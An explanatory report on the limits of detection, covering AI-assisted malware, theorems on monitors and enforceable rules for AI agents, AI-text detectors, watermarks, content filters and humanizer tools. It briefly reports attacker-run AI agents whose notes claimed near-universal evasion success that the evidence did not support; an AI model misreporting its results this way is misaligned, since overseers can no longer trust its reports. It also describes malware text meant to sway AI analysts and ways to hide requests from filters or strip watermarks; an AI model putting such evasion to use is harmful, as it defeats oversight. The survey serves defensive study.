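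Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a case in which several layers of detection worked together. A malicious program posing as a recipe finder reached more than 50 organizations. It had a valid digital signature (a publisher's certificate, unrelated to the byte signatures antivirus uses), so the check of the file alone let it pass at first. It then raised suspicion because its signer was uncommon among the organization's computers and its contents were almost perfectly random, as packed or encrypted data usually is. It was blocked after analysis in a sandbox (a controlled environment for running suspect programs) identified it as malicious.

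The rarity of the signer is a measure of reputation and the randomness of the contents is a surface feature, but Unit 42 credits "behavioral analytics" with detecting both. Vendors use the word "behavioral" loosely, so their reports of what behavioral detection catches can include much that is unrelated to a program's actions.

Antivirus makers have used byte signatures since the first scanners, but have increasingly supplemented them with other methods. Behavioral detection has also lasted, although it slows computers, raises false alarms and requires large teams of analysts, and the monitoring software itself occasionally causes damage. This history does not establish that another field will follow the same course. Antivirus companies had software on the victim's machine and permission to interrupt what happened there. A company that runs its own AI agents can have the same access and permission,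 but a teacher who receives a finished essay cannot observe or interrupt how it was written.

### Malware that asks a language model for new code

In 2025, researchers found malware that queries a language model while it runs. Malware that rewrites its own source code is much older. Win32/Apparition, a virus described in *Hunting for Metamorphic*, carried its source code, and when it found a compiler on the victim's machine, it added or removed junk code and recompiled itself. A language model can make deeper changes, and malware that uses one doesn't need its own mutation engine.

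Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, malware that Google's analysts identified in early June of that year. One version contained instructions for Google's Gemini model to rewrite the entire program every hour. PROMPTFLUX was still experimental. Its developer had disabled the function that would have installed the new code, and the malware could not yet compromise a victim's computer or network. Google shut down the accounts and other resources behind it.

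PROMPTFLUX also had more constant parts than its design suggests. Each rewritten version was supposed to keep the same decoy program, Gemini access key and logic for the next rewrite, and every version had to contact Gemini. According to Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), Google found the malware by searching uploads to VirusTotal, a popular malware-scanning service, for code that called Gemini. The malware's developer had been uploading new versions there, probably to learn whether they evaded detection. Evaders usually benefit from trying the detector first, but this testing gave defenders a copy of the malware before it was ready.

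A second program, PROMPTSTEAL, was already in use against targets in Ukraine. It requests commands from a hosted model for collecting documents and system information, then runs them. Google attributes it to APT28, a hacking group that works for the Russian government, and calls it the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. Sophos, which knows the program as LameHug, writes that the generated commands make static analysis (examining the code without running it) far less useful. Traffic to AI services is then one of the few reliable signs of the malware. That sign may become less reliable as more ordinary office software calls the same services, and it would disappear if malware carried its own model, though Sophos cites a review by the security company Recorded Future that found no confirmed case of this.

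Other attackers use models to disguise malware before deploying it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described two malware families, also aimed at Ukrainian organizations, that hide their purpose among large amounts of harmless model-written code. One, LONGSTREAM, contains 32 separate checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time. Google reports that AI has sped up the development of polymorphic malware, but describes many of the efforts as experimental.

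Defenders mostly answer that such programs still have to act. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2024), an entry on polymorphic code in a public catalog of attack techniques, recommends antivirus software together with behavior-based prevention. The entry, which MITRE revised in May 2026, also suggests looking for programs whose files or memory change between runs. A monitor can record the rewriting if it happens on the victim's machine, but not if the attacker does it elsewhere and sends out only the result.

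Unit 42 gathered 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, from programs that call a model to ordinary malware with "ChatGPT" in the file name. Only 12 had appeared on computers running the company's endpoint software, which raised an alert for all of them. Most of the others were demonstrations, security tests or conventional malware using a well-known AI name. Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how the finished program behaves, and that existing methods catch it.

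This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Palo Alto Networks sells the products in question, and the endpoint data ends in June 2025. More importantly, the researchers searched the company's records for files already identified as malicious, so the 405 could not include an AI-written program that no one had recognized. The study shows that known AI-related malware was rare on those computers and that the products could detect it, but it can't show how much unknown malware they missed.

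Malware analysts often can't tell whether AI was involved. In an interview with Zorz (2026) for *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope*, Lindsay Kaye, vice president of threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, said she had not knowingly taken apart any fully AI-written malware in her current job. Kaye looks for tidy comments, uniform log messages and emojis as signs of AI, but compiling the code removes the comments. Sophos thinks the true number of AI-assisted attacks is higher than any vendor can prove.

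The most serious recent evidence is a case Sophos discovered in May 2026, in which an attacker was using about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against commercial endpoint products, including Sophos's own. The agents recorded each result and used it in the next round. In days, they produced nearly 80 modules and tried more than 70 evasion techniques, work that Sophos thinks would have taken a human developer weeks. The agents reported almost universal success in their notes, but Sophos's analysts found that the evidence did not fully support this. The same attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data.

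An attacker can thus buy a behavioral detector and privately change the malware until it triggers no alert, much as virus writers could with signature scanners. Private testing also avoids the mistake PROMPTFLUX's author made. Sophos learned of the operation only because the attacker ran it on a device inside a customer's network. The attacker cannot so easily test the malware against the rest of the defense, such as the victim's normal patterns of activity or an analyst who reads the alerts.

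Some of those analysts are now language models, and malware authors have begun adding text aimed at them. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 samples from four malware families that Cisco's Talos security group collected between January 2025 and July 2026. All four families contain text meant to persuade an AI system that the file is harmless or otherwise disrupt its analysis. The best techniques swayed the outcome in the attacker's favor in about 35% of test runs. But the text has to be readable to work, so a scanner can search for it. The earliest example, a short comment in a program called FRUITSHELL, turned up word for word in nine unrelated scripts over the next 15 months, and a plain string signature finds it in all of them.

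## Theory: what has been proved about the limits of detection

No program can identify every virus without making mistakes. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved this in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), six years before the first polymorphic virus appeared. Antivirus makers brought polymorphic viruses under control anyway, so a correct proof that detection is impossible can still leave a lot of room for detection. How much room depends on the proof's assumptions, as it does for the newer results about AI text, watermarks and filters.

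### A virus that contradicts its detector

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that can alter other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. Whether a program is a virus therefore depends on what it does.

Suppose someone had a perfect detector, one that correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus" for any program. A virus writer could put a copy of the detector inside a new program that runs it on itself. If the answer is "virus", the program infects nothing. If the answer is "not a virus", it infects other files. Either answer is wrong, so a perfect detector can't exist.

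The limit applies whether the detector matches bytes or runs the program in a simulated computer for an hour and observes its behavior. The program responds only to the verdict, so any method that must give a verdict before the program acts faces the same contradiction.

Cohen also made a looser argument about behavior. A compiler (a program that turns source code into a working program) can compile a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by his definition. Whether this is legitimate or an attack depends on what someone fed into the compiler, so anyone watching the action would also have to judge the input.

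The 1984 text anticipates polymorphism by describing a virus that inserts random filler between its necessary instructions. It also proves that no program can always determine whether two variants are equivalent. The proof uses the same trick, with each of two variants running the supposed comparison program on the pair. If the program finds them equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0, so they differ. If it finds them different, neither prints anything, so they behave alike.

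The theorem does not settle how well an imperfect detector can do. Cohen points out that for any particular virus there is a scheme that detects it, and for any particular scheme there is a virus that evades it. The suggested response was to accept some false positives and false negatives, and to report events that are rare in normal use. An attacker who learned the reporting threshold could keep a virus below it, but this might slow the virus down.

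### Stopping a forbidden step

A monitor that watches a program run doesn't have to predict what the program will do. Suppose the rule is that no program may write to another program's file. The monitor stops Cohen's contradictory virus at the step where it tries to infect something, and doesn't need to act if the virus never tries.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers a monitor that observes only the steps a program has taken and the one it is about to take, and that can only halt the program. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Because the monitor can't observe future steps, every violation of a rule it enforces must include a definite step after which nothing the program does could make the run acceptable.

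One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. If the program has, the monitor halts it at its next attempt to send.

Other reasonable rules fall outside this class. A monitor can't guarantee that a seller eventually delivers after a customer pays, because the seller could always deliver later. It also can't exactly enforce the rule that a program's output must reveal nothing about a secret, because that depends on what the program would have printed if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It could enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after the program reads the secret, but this would also block harmless messages.

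The result also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and can halt the program, and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. The person writing the rule has to know every way of doing the forbidden thing. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deep in its internals. Cohen's compiler example applies here too, since a rule against writing to program files would also stop compilers and software updates. A monitor doesn't have to predict what a program will do, but someone still has to define the forbidden step so that the rule stops attacks and allows ordinary work.

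*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies both lines of thought to an AI assistant that writes programs and submits them to a gatekeeper. If the rule is never to perform a certain operation, watching programs run will catch every violation, but no method can clear every safe program in advance. One example is a program that checks even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026.

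A time limit removes the impossibility in principle. If the rule covers only a program's first million steps, the gatekeeper can run the program for a million steps and check whether it breaks the rule. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take nearly the whole time limit on some programs, so for those it is little faster than running them.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to AI agents that send email and move money. A gate that checks each action before it happens can enforce a daily cap on payments to each recipient exactly, because it only has to add up the amounts. It can also enforce a rule that the agent sends nothing after the user withdraws permission. But a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients requires some fallible judge to decide what counts as personal data. For any rate of misses that the gate's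 owner will tolerate, there is a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions that no combination of checks using the same information can improve on.

Ray adds that tests on a fixed list of actions may not reveal this trade-off as it occurs in actual use, because a blocked agent may try something else. The advantage of monitoring actions is therefore greatest when the forbidden act is easy to recognize. When a rule depends on what a message means, an agent monitor is subject to the same statistical limit as an AI-text detector.

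### The distance between human and AI writing

The limit for AI text depends on a quantity called total variation distance, or TV, which measures how different two sources of text are. If P<sub>H</sub>(x) is the probability that a human source produces the text x, and P<sub>A</sub>(x) is the probability that an AI source does, then

TV = ½ × the sum, over all possible texts x, of |P<sub>H</sub>(x) − P<sub>A</sub>(x)|.

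The total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0 if both sources produce each text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) states the limit in its simplest form: no detector's balanced accuracy can exceed (1 + TV)/2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI texts that the detector flags and the share of human texts that it clears.

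Suppose there were only two possible essays, one plain and one ornate. People write the plain one 40% of the time, and a model writes it 60% of the time, so TV is 0.2. The best detector flags every plain essay, which catches 60% of the AI essays and clears 60% of the human ones. Its balanced accuracy is 60%, the maximum given by the formula.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Schnell considers a detector given the exact probability of every text under both sources. It does best by always choosing the more likely source, and it is wrong whenever the text came from the other one. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, its error rate is (1 − TV)/2. A better program can't lower that rate, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

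At a fixed false positive rate, the share of AI texts a detector catches can't exceed that rate plus the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text.

| TV | Highest possible balanced accuracy | Most AI text a detector could catch at a 1% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.98 | 99% | 99% |

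Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, were the first to apply this kind of bound to AI text. They argued that more advanced models would write more like people, which would reduce TV and make detection harder. Unlike the bound, which is a theorem, this prediction rests on an assumption about how models develop.

Sadasivan and colleagues had limited evidence that more capable models write more like people. They found that larger networks imitated a small artificial language more closely, and that larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, were closer to human web text. For the second test, they sorted all words and word fragments into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, because comparing full texts was not feasible. Grouping can hide differences between two sources but can't create them, so the true distances may have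 been much larger. They acknowledge that the true total variation distance is extremely hard to estimate. A more capable model also doesn't necessarily write more like people in general, since its developer may train it to write in a particular style.

### More text, and a detector that moves first

Even when the ceiling on accuracy is low for one short text, it can be high for many texts from the same source. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that as long as TV is above zero, enough independent samples from the same source will bring accuracy as close to 100% as anyone wants. In the example of the plain and ornate essays, a detector that sees 25 essays from one source and judges by the more common type is right about 85% of the time, up from 60% with one essay. With 101 essays, it is right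 about 98% of the time. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples the number.

The two results are compatible, since one limits detection from a given observation and the other describes how detection changes with more observations. The reply is most useful for cases like Chakraborty and colleagues' motivating example, a social media account with many posts. A teacher usually has one essay, and its sentences are not independent samples. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) also bounds how the distance grows with length, but it builds its long texts by joining independent shorter ones. Schnell notes that a longer text can never make the best possible detector worse, but that the detector's error rate need not fall to zero without further assumptions.

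Both results also simplify by treating human writing as one source. A child in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language write differently, and a general detector has to separate all such writers from all models. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that a detector's developer can generate as much text as needed from a known model but has no comparable way to sample every group of human writers. A large average distance between human and model text can therefore hide a small distance for a particular group, whose members would face more false accusations.

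For current models, the distance seems large. Ren and colleagues report that detectors can be more than 99% accurate when they are trained and tested on the same kind of text, and that a single sentence can be enough. By the formula, a balanced accuracy of 99% requires a TV of at least 0.98. So for the kinds of writing they tested, overlap with human writing was not what limited detectors.

According to Ren and colleagues, detectors are limited because their developers act before evaders do. A developer trains a detector, releases it and leaves it unchanged for a while, so an evader can keep revising a text until it passes. Many dividing lines can perfectly separate the human text from the AI text in a training set, but some of them will put new or rewritten AI text on the human side. In their experiments, a new detector trained on examples of AI text rewritten to evade an earlier one could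 still separate such text from human text almost perfectly. The rewriting had made the text different from what the old detector was trained to recognize without making it the same as human writing. Polymorphic viruses had a similar advantage, since they only had to avoid matching the signature and didn't have to look like ordinary programs.

Ren and colleagues therefore propose a detector that adjusts itself to the unlabeled texts it receives. They prove that this can in principle recover a correct dividing line between human and AI writing, assuming the two remain separable. Adjusting the detector won't help if the two converge.

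### Watermarks

Watermarking deliberately increases TV by moving a model's output away from ordinary writing. Sadasivan and colleagues note that the ceiling for unaltered watermarked text can therefore be close to 100%. It is harder to establish whether the watermark can survive changes to the text.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that under two assumptions a strong watermark is impossible, even if its detector uses a secret key. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the output significantly worse. The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an altered answer is still as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make random alterations that preserve quality often enough, and that lead to the whole range of good answers without taking too long. The proof works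 because a detector with few false alarms can count only a small share of all good answers as watermarked, so most of the answers the attacker can reach are unmarked.

The theorem requires the altered answer to keep its quality but not its meaning, so a different essay that would earn the same grade counts as a success. That is enough for a student who only wants the grade, but not for someone who needs to preserve particular facts. The theorem also doesn't rule out weak watermarks, which survive copying and limited editing. Zhang and colleagues think these can still help keep AI text out of training data or make cheating less convenient.

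*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two assumptions hold in practice. If random alterations could turn a text into any other good answer, nobody could tell which of two originals an altered text came from. Language models identified the correct original in all 4,555 tests, in some cases after hundreds of alterations. The best automated judge of quality scored only about 77% against human judgments.

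The first finding is a real objection to the proof, but it doesn't show that watermarks survive, because a text can lose its watermark and still keep recognizable traces of its origin. The second finding depends on the models available in early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues had predicted that their assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved.

*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) gives a limit on how much tampering one family of watermarks, those built on cryptographic error-correcting codes, can survive. This is more useful to developers than the general impossibility result, because they can compare the limit with how much editing users do.

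### Filters that cannot keep up

Content filters have to judge meaning, and *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that in general no program can do this reliably. Part of the case resembles Cohen's. Language models write code, and a filter might have to decide whether that code is malicious. Under Rice's theorem, no program can decide for all programs whether they have a given property, if the property concerns what they compute and some programs have it while others don't. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, whose memory and outputs are finite.

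Their second argument does apply to outputs of limited length. If a model can encode its answer in any reversible way, and the recipient knows how to decode it, a harmless-looking answer might be a forbidden one in disguise. A filter with access to the answer but not the code would have to forbid everything or allow everything. This conclusion follows only if the filter must treat possible disguises the same as actual ones. A real filter can refuse text that looks encoded, although this also blocks some legitimate requests. Glukhov and colleagues also point out that someone could assemble a forbidden result from answers that are each acceptable. They conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and add measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

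*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on the difference in computing power between a model and the filter that protects it. Companies want the filter to be much cheaper to run than the model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method that hides a message quickly but requires a set amount of computation to read it. If a harmful request is hidden this way, a model that can do the computation can read and follow it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish it from an innocent request.

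The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure, that the filter is substantially weaker than the model, and that the filter can't inspect the model's internals. It also proves only that some model with this weakness exists. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but reply that in cryptography, weaknesses that seemed artificial have led to real attacks.

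The comparison with encrypted viruses suggests that a filter should check after the model has solved the puzzle, just as a scanner can check a virus after it has decrypted itself. By then the request exists in readable form inside the model, and the answer may be plainly harmful. Ball and colleagues also prove a second theorem, about filters that check answers, which holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. But it assumes a kind of harm that neither the model nor the filter can recognize directly, such as a hidden discriminatory effect in a complex business plan. They agree that if a harmful answer is easy to recognize, it is also easy to filter.

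### From impossibility to error rates

These proofs give practitioners good reason to distrust any vendor who promises a detector that never errs. They are much less helpful for choosing between two imperfect detectors. Cohen's theorem applies equally to a scanner that misses one virus in a million and one that misses half of them. The total variation bound does put a numerical limit on detector performance, but calculating it requires knowing the total variation distance, and the best evidence about that distance comes from testing detectors.

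The proofs about programs also concern the worst case. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical". Pérez-Acle also states that the theorems do not establish a probability of harm. This is reassuring for ordinary mistakes by an AI agent, but less so when someone deliberately searches for the rare cases.

The theorems also give little information about how much work evasion takes. The attacker in *Watermarks in the Sand* is "efficient" in the mathematical sense, but may still need hundreds of alterations and a judge of quality that doesn't yet exist. Generic decryption didn't disprove Cohen's theorem, but it greatly reduced the work of adding a new virus to a scanner.

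Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends redefining the problem. In Pérez-Acle's example of how to do this, a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none it must refuse. It can reject the rest, including some safe programs, so it doesn't need a correct verdict on every program.

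## Controlled tests of AI-text detectors

Researchers measure detectors' accuracy by running them on texts whose origin they already know. Pangram, the commercial detector that appears in most of these tests, has caught anywhere from under 4% to 100% of AI text, depending on the test. Most of this variation is due to whether someone rewrote the text to evade detection and whether Pangram had trained on text like it.

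### How the detectors work

Most of the stronger detectors are trained classifiers. A developer collects texts that people wrote before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, then has language models write a counterpart, or "mirror", to each one. When a person's review of a toaster is paired with an AI review of the same toaster, the classifier can't tell them apart by subject and has to learn from how they are written. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), the developers also reduce false positives by finding human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and adding them to its training data.

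A trained classifier can perform much worse on text unlike its training data. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on human texts and the output of 41 models. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 98.9% of AI texts from the same collection but only 53.2% in an unfamiliar test set. A simpler classifier, which used features a general language model had learned without being trained for detection, caught 89% of the unfamiliar texts.

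Statistical detectors need no examples of AI writing. A language model reads the text and calculates, for each word, how probable that word was given the words before it. Models tend to pick probable words, so a text with few surprises is more likely to come from one. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × the sum of log p<sub>i</sub>),

where n is the number of words and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of the i-th word. If every word had a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. At 1 in 50 it is 50, and the text looks more human. Epoch AI, a research group that has tested several detectors, describes the commercial detector GPTZero as relying on perplexity and on how much the surprise varies across a text. Binoculars, a research detector, compares the predictions of two models, which helps when a text is surprising only because its subject is unusual.

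This method seems to be becoming less effective. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested Binoculars and a similar detector on prose from US federal agencies and on versions that 2026 AI models had rewritten in a stereotypical AI style. It measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The two detectors got 0.37 and 0.39, so both usually gave the human text the higher score.

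The newest method is to ask a general-purpose model to estimate how much of a text AI wrote. Desai and colleagues gave each model one document and fixed instructions, with no web access or samples for comparison. The model had to list the features it noticed, with quotations, before giving its estimate. Older models did this poorly, and few people took the approach seriously until recently. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 did so 94% of the time. The method has also become cheap. At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents costs $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1.

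### The pessimism of 2023

In 2023 experts generally thought that detection had failed. In *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, the security specialist Schneier (2023) wrote, "I don't think the detectors are going to win this arms race." Schneier quoted OpenAI as saying that no detector had proved reliable and that its own attempt had labeled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the question, since it sold the model whose output people most wanted to detect, but outside researchers agreed. Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* quotes a much-cited 2023 test of 14 tools that found them "neither accurate nor reliable".

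*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) describes two other results from that year that shaped opinion. Krishna and colleagues showed that a paraphrasing model could hide AI text from detectors, and Liang and colleagues found that detectors flagged more than 60% of English-test essays by non-native speakers.

Shill and Nandi then ran the 2023 paraphraser against nine openly available detectors. It still lowered the share of AI text that each one caught at a 1% false positive rate, but the drop was modest for the better ones. Binoculars, for example, went from 74% to 68%. The paraphraser leaves traces that some detectors pick up. Shill and Nandi point out that newer paraphrasers built specifically for evasion still work, so the loss of effectiveness is specific to the older tool.

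### Tests that the detectors passed

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran the test that most changed the assessment of AI-text detectors. They took 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, novels, résumés and restaurant reviews, and had each of four current models write a matching passage for each one. They declared no financial ties to the companies. The results below use a cutoff halfway along each detector's scale.

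| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, depending on the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The RoBERTa detector in the last row, which its developers trained on GPT-2 output, missed almost no AI text because it flagged almost everything. This is a good reason to distrust any single accuracy figure. It also shows that detectors' bad reputation in 2023 came partly from tools that nobody should still be using. Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% on restaurant reviews under 50 words, but this figure is rough because the test included only 160 passages that short across all genres.

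The largest recent test, by Desai and colleagues, covers 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, with almost no false positives. One author, Bradley Emi, works at Pangram. Gemini's result is some reassurance about bias, since a Pangram employee has no obvious reason to want a cheaper product to do as well.

Pangram produced no false positives on 9,687 human documents, so its true false positive rate is probably below about 0.03%. The company puts the rate for Pangram 4 at 0.0041%, or one error in 24,000 documents, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. At that rate, the expected number of errors in a sample of this size is 0.4, so the result is consistent with the company's claim, but the sample is too small to confirm it. Desai and colleagues also excluded non-English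 documents and some web text of doubtful origin. On 812 news articles newer than all the models, Gemini flagged 0.5% of those that Pangram classified as human, and nobody knows which detector was right.

The detectors' training data may include public test collections, which would make the test too easy. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories newer than the training data, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. They also changed every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026, in case the detectors were labeling texts as human just because they seemed old. This changed almost none of the strongest detectors' verdicts.

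Epoch AI tested the versions of three detectors available in June 2026 on text that included 495 human passages by 99 well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, most of them fiction. When researchers asked three leading models for a short piece on a subject, no detector missed more than 1% of the results. When the models imitated a particular author, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%, and in scientific writing all three missed about a quarter or more. The imitations came from ordinary requests to write in someone's style and were not designed to evade the detectors.

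### New models and deliberate evasion

Ren and colleagues measured how detection changes when the text changes after a detector's release. Pangram caught 96.0% of scientific abstracts that a model had rewritten in an ordinary way, but 27.0% of those rewritten specifically to evade it. They checked that the rewritten abstracts generally kept their content, so the drop didn't come from a loss of meaning.

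Detection can fall even when nobody is trying to evade it. When OpenAI released GPT 5.4 on March 5, 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram flagged only 34% of its abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted, although it was nearly perfect on older models. In Pangram's own test at the time, it caught 99.5% of GPT 5.4's text. The difference might come from the length of the texts or the kind of writing. But Pangram (2026) acknowledged in May that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human, and released an update that it said caught several times as much of that text. Ren and colleagues also found that detection was much better after the update.

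The gap in detection lasted about ten weeks. In 1991, users of virus scanners waited up to five months for reliable detection of the Tequila virus. The comparison makes AI-text detectors look slightly better than they are, because Tequila was a single virus and new language models come out every few weeks.

Retraining doesn't remove the developer's disadvantage of having to move first, because the evader then works against the new detector. Ren and colleagues tested this over three rounds with their own detector, retraining it each time on all the evasive text so far. Later versions took more attempts to beat, but evaders still beat them, and in the last round the retrained detector caught 49.2% of the new AI text. Developers are also slow because they don't know who wrote the texts that customers send them. To retrain in the usual way, they first have to collect or produce examples with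 known authors.

### A detector that keeps adapting

Their alternative learns from those unlabeled texts. Suppose a detector has 1,000 abstracts that people certainly wrote and receives 1,000 new ones, half of them written by AI. It searches for a rule that flags none of the known human abstracts and as many of the new ones as possible. The new human abstracts resemble the known ones, so the rule will leave most of them unflagged too. The abstracts it does flag will therefore be mostly AI text, even if nobody has labeled an example of it.

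This method detected 93.3% of the text on which Pangram's detection rate had fallen to 27.0%. After three rounds, it still detected 99% of AI text, with a balanced accuracy of 94.4%. It also worked on text from models that were not in the detector's training data.

The comparison with Pangram isn't quite fair, because Ren and colleagues' detector specialized in scientific abstracts and had unlabeled samples of the rewriting it was tested on. Pangram is a general product and had neither advantage. The method also needs a batch of incoming texts that includes enough AI writing of the same sort, which a detection company regularly receives but a teacher with one essay doesn't have.

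The method relies on thousands of people using the same few models and rewriting tools, which gives their texts something in common. Antivirus makers benefited in the same way in 1992, when recognizing Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine meant recognizing every virus that used it. An adapting detector would have much less to learn from a disguise that only one person used, and only once.

### Humanizers against Pangram

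Humanizers rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Companies sell them openly, and published results alternately favor detectors and humanizers as developers update both.

In 2025, Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one commercial humanizer. GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten passages in most categories, while Pangram still detected nearly all the longer ones. *One pager brief on Pangram Labs* reproduces figures from another experiment, in which a basic version of Pangram detected 73% of humanized texts and a version trained on such texts detected 94%.

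Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, got nearly the opposite result with a different humanizer. They tested Pangram 3.2, the version before the May 2026 update, and GPTZero on AI-written versions of academic abstracts. Before the humanizer was applied, Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the abstracts that a model had written from scratch. Afterward, each detector flagged under 4% of all the AI versions.

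Pangram then reported that its May update caught twice as many humanized texts as before, and according to The Decoder, the company now claims that Pangram 4 catches 98.83% across 13 common humanizers. Wang and colleagues provide a partial outside check, using data from a public leaderboard that runs humanized texts through seven commercial detectors each month. In October 2026, text from the humanizer that had beaten Karr and colleagues' detectors scored only 13% human on average, while text from the most evasive tool on the list scored 96%. The settings and source texts differed from those in Karr and colleagues' experiment, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but it looks as if one of the most effective humanizers of early 2026 had mostly stopped working by the fall and another had taken its place.

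A customer choosing a humanizer can read the same leaderboard.

### Is rewriting free?

A random change is less likely to make text unreadable than to break a program. A sentence with a wrong date still reads well, so this kind of damage is easy to overlook.

Wang and colleagues used a program to extract numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases from each source text and check whether humanizing preserved them. The 11 commercial tools each changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the damage was to quoted phrases, many of which were sample wordings or rhetorical questions rather than anything a person had said. Counting only numbers and names, the share of damaged documents ranged from 11% to 58%. The ranking of individual tools means little, because there were only 20 eligible documents per tool and AI systems, not people, checked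 the program's accuracy. The finding that every tool damaged some documents is more reliable.

The tools that evaded detection best tended to damage the text more, but the tendency was too weak to distinguish from chance, so it does not show that evasion requires damage. One tool kept all 23 names and 53 of the 56 numbers, and the detectors still rated its text 77% human on average. A publicly downloadable model kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in factual government prose, though it reworded most of the quotations despite instructions to leave them alone.

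Humanizing also lengthened Karr and colleagues' abstracts from an average of 180 words to 229 and made their vocabulary less varied. Pangram argued in August 2025 that most of the humanized texts it missed were so garbled that a reader would notice at once. That may have been true then, but it is hard to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' abstracts or with the tools that kept nearly every fact.

The main drawback of rewriting is the time it takes to compare the result with the original. If an error gets through, a student might lose a mark for one wrong date, but a journalist who publishes an altered quotation may face much more serious consequences.

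### Honest writers who use AI

Karr and colleagues' findings on light editing are more troubling. They collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. When a model polished abstracts without access to the rest of the article, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Researchers who have a model polish their prose, and disclose it, are therefore far more likely to be flagged than those who have a model write everything and then use a paid humanizer.

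Whether these flags are errors depends on the rules. The model did rewrite the abstracts, and its instructions allowed much more than fixing grammar. A detector that flags the result has correctly found AI wording, but it can't determine who did the research.

Pangram also flagged 14.9% of the unaltered recent abstracts, ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Some researchers probably used AI to write theirs. But abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary also tended to score higher, and both are common in theology. The data are not enough to determine how much of the difference between fields comes from AI use.

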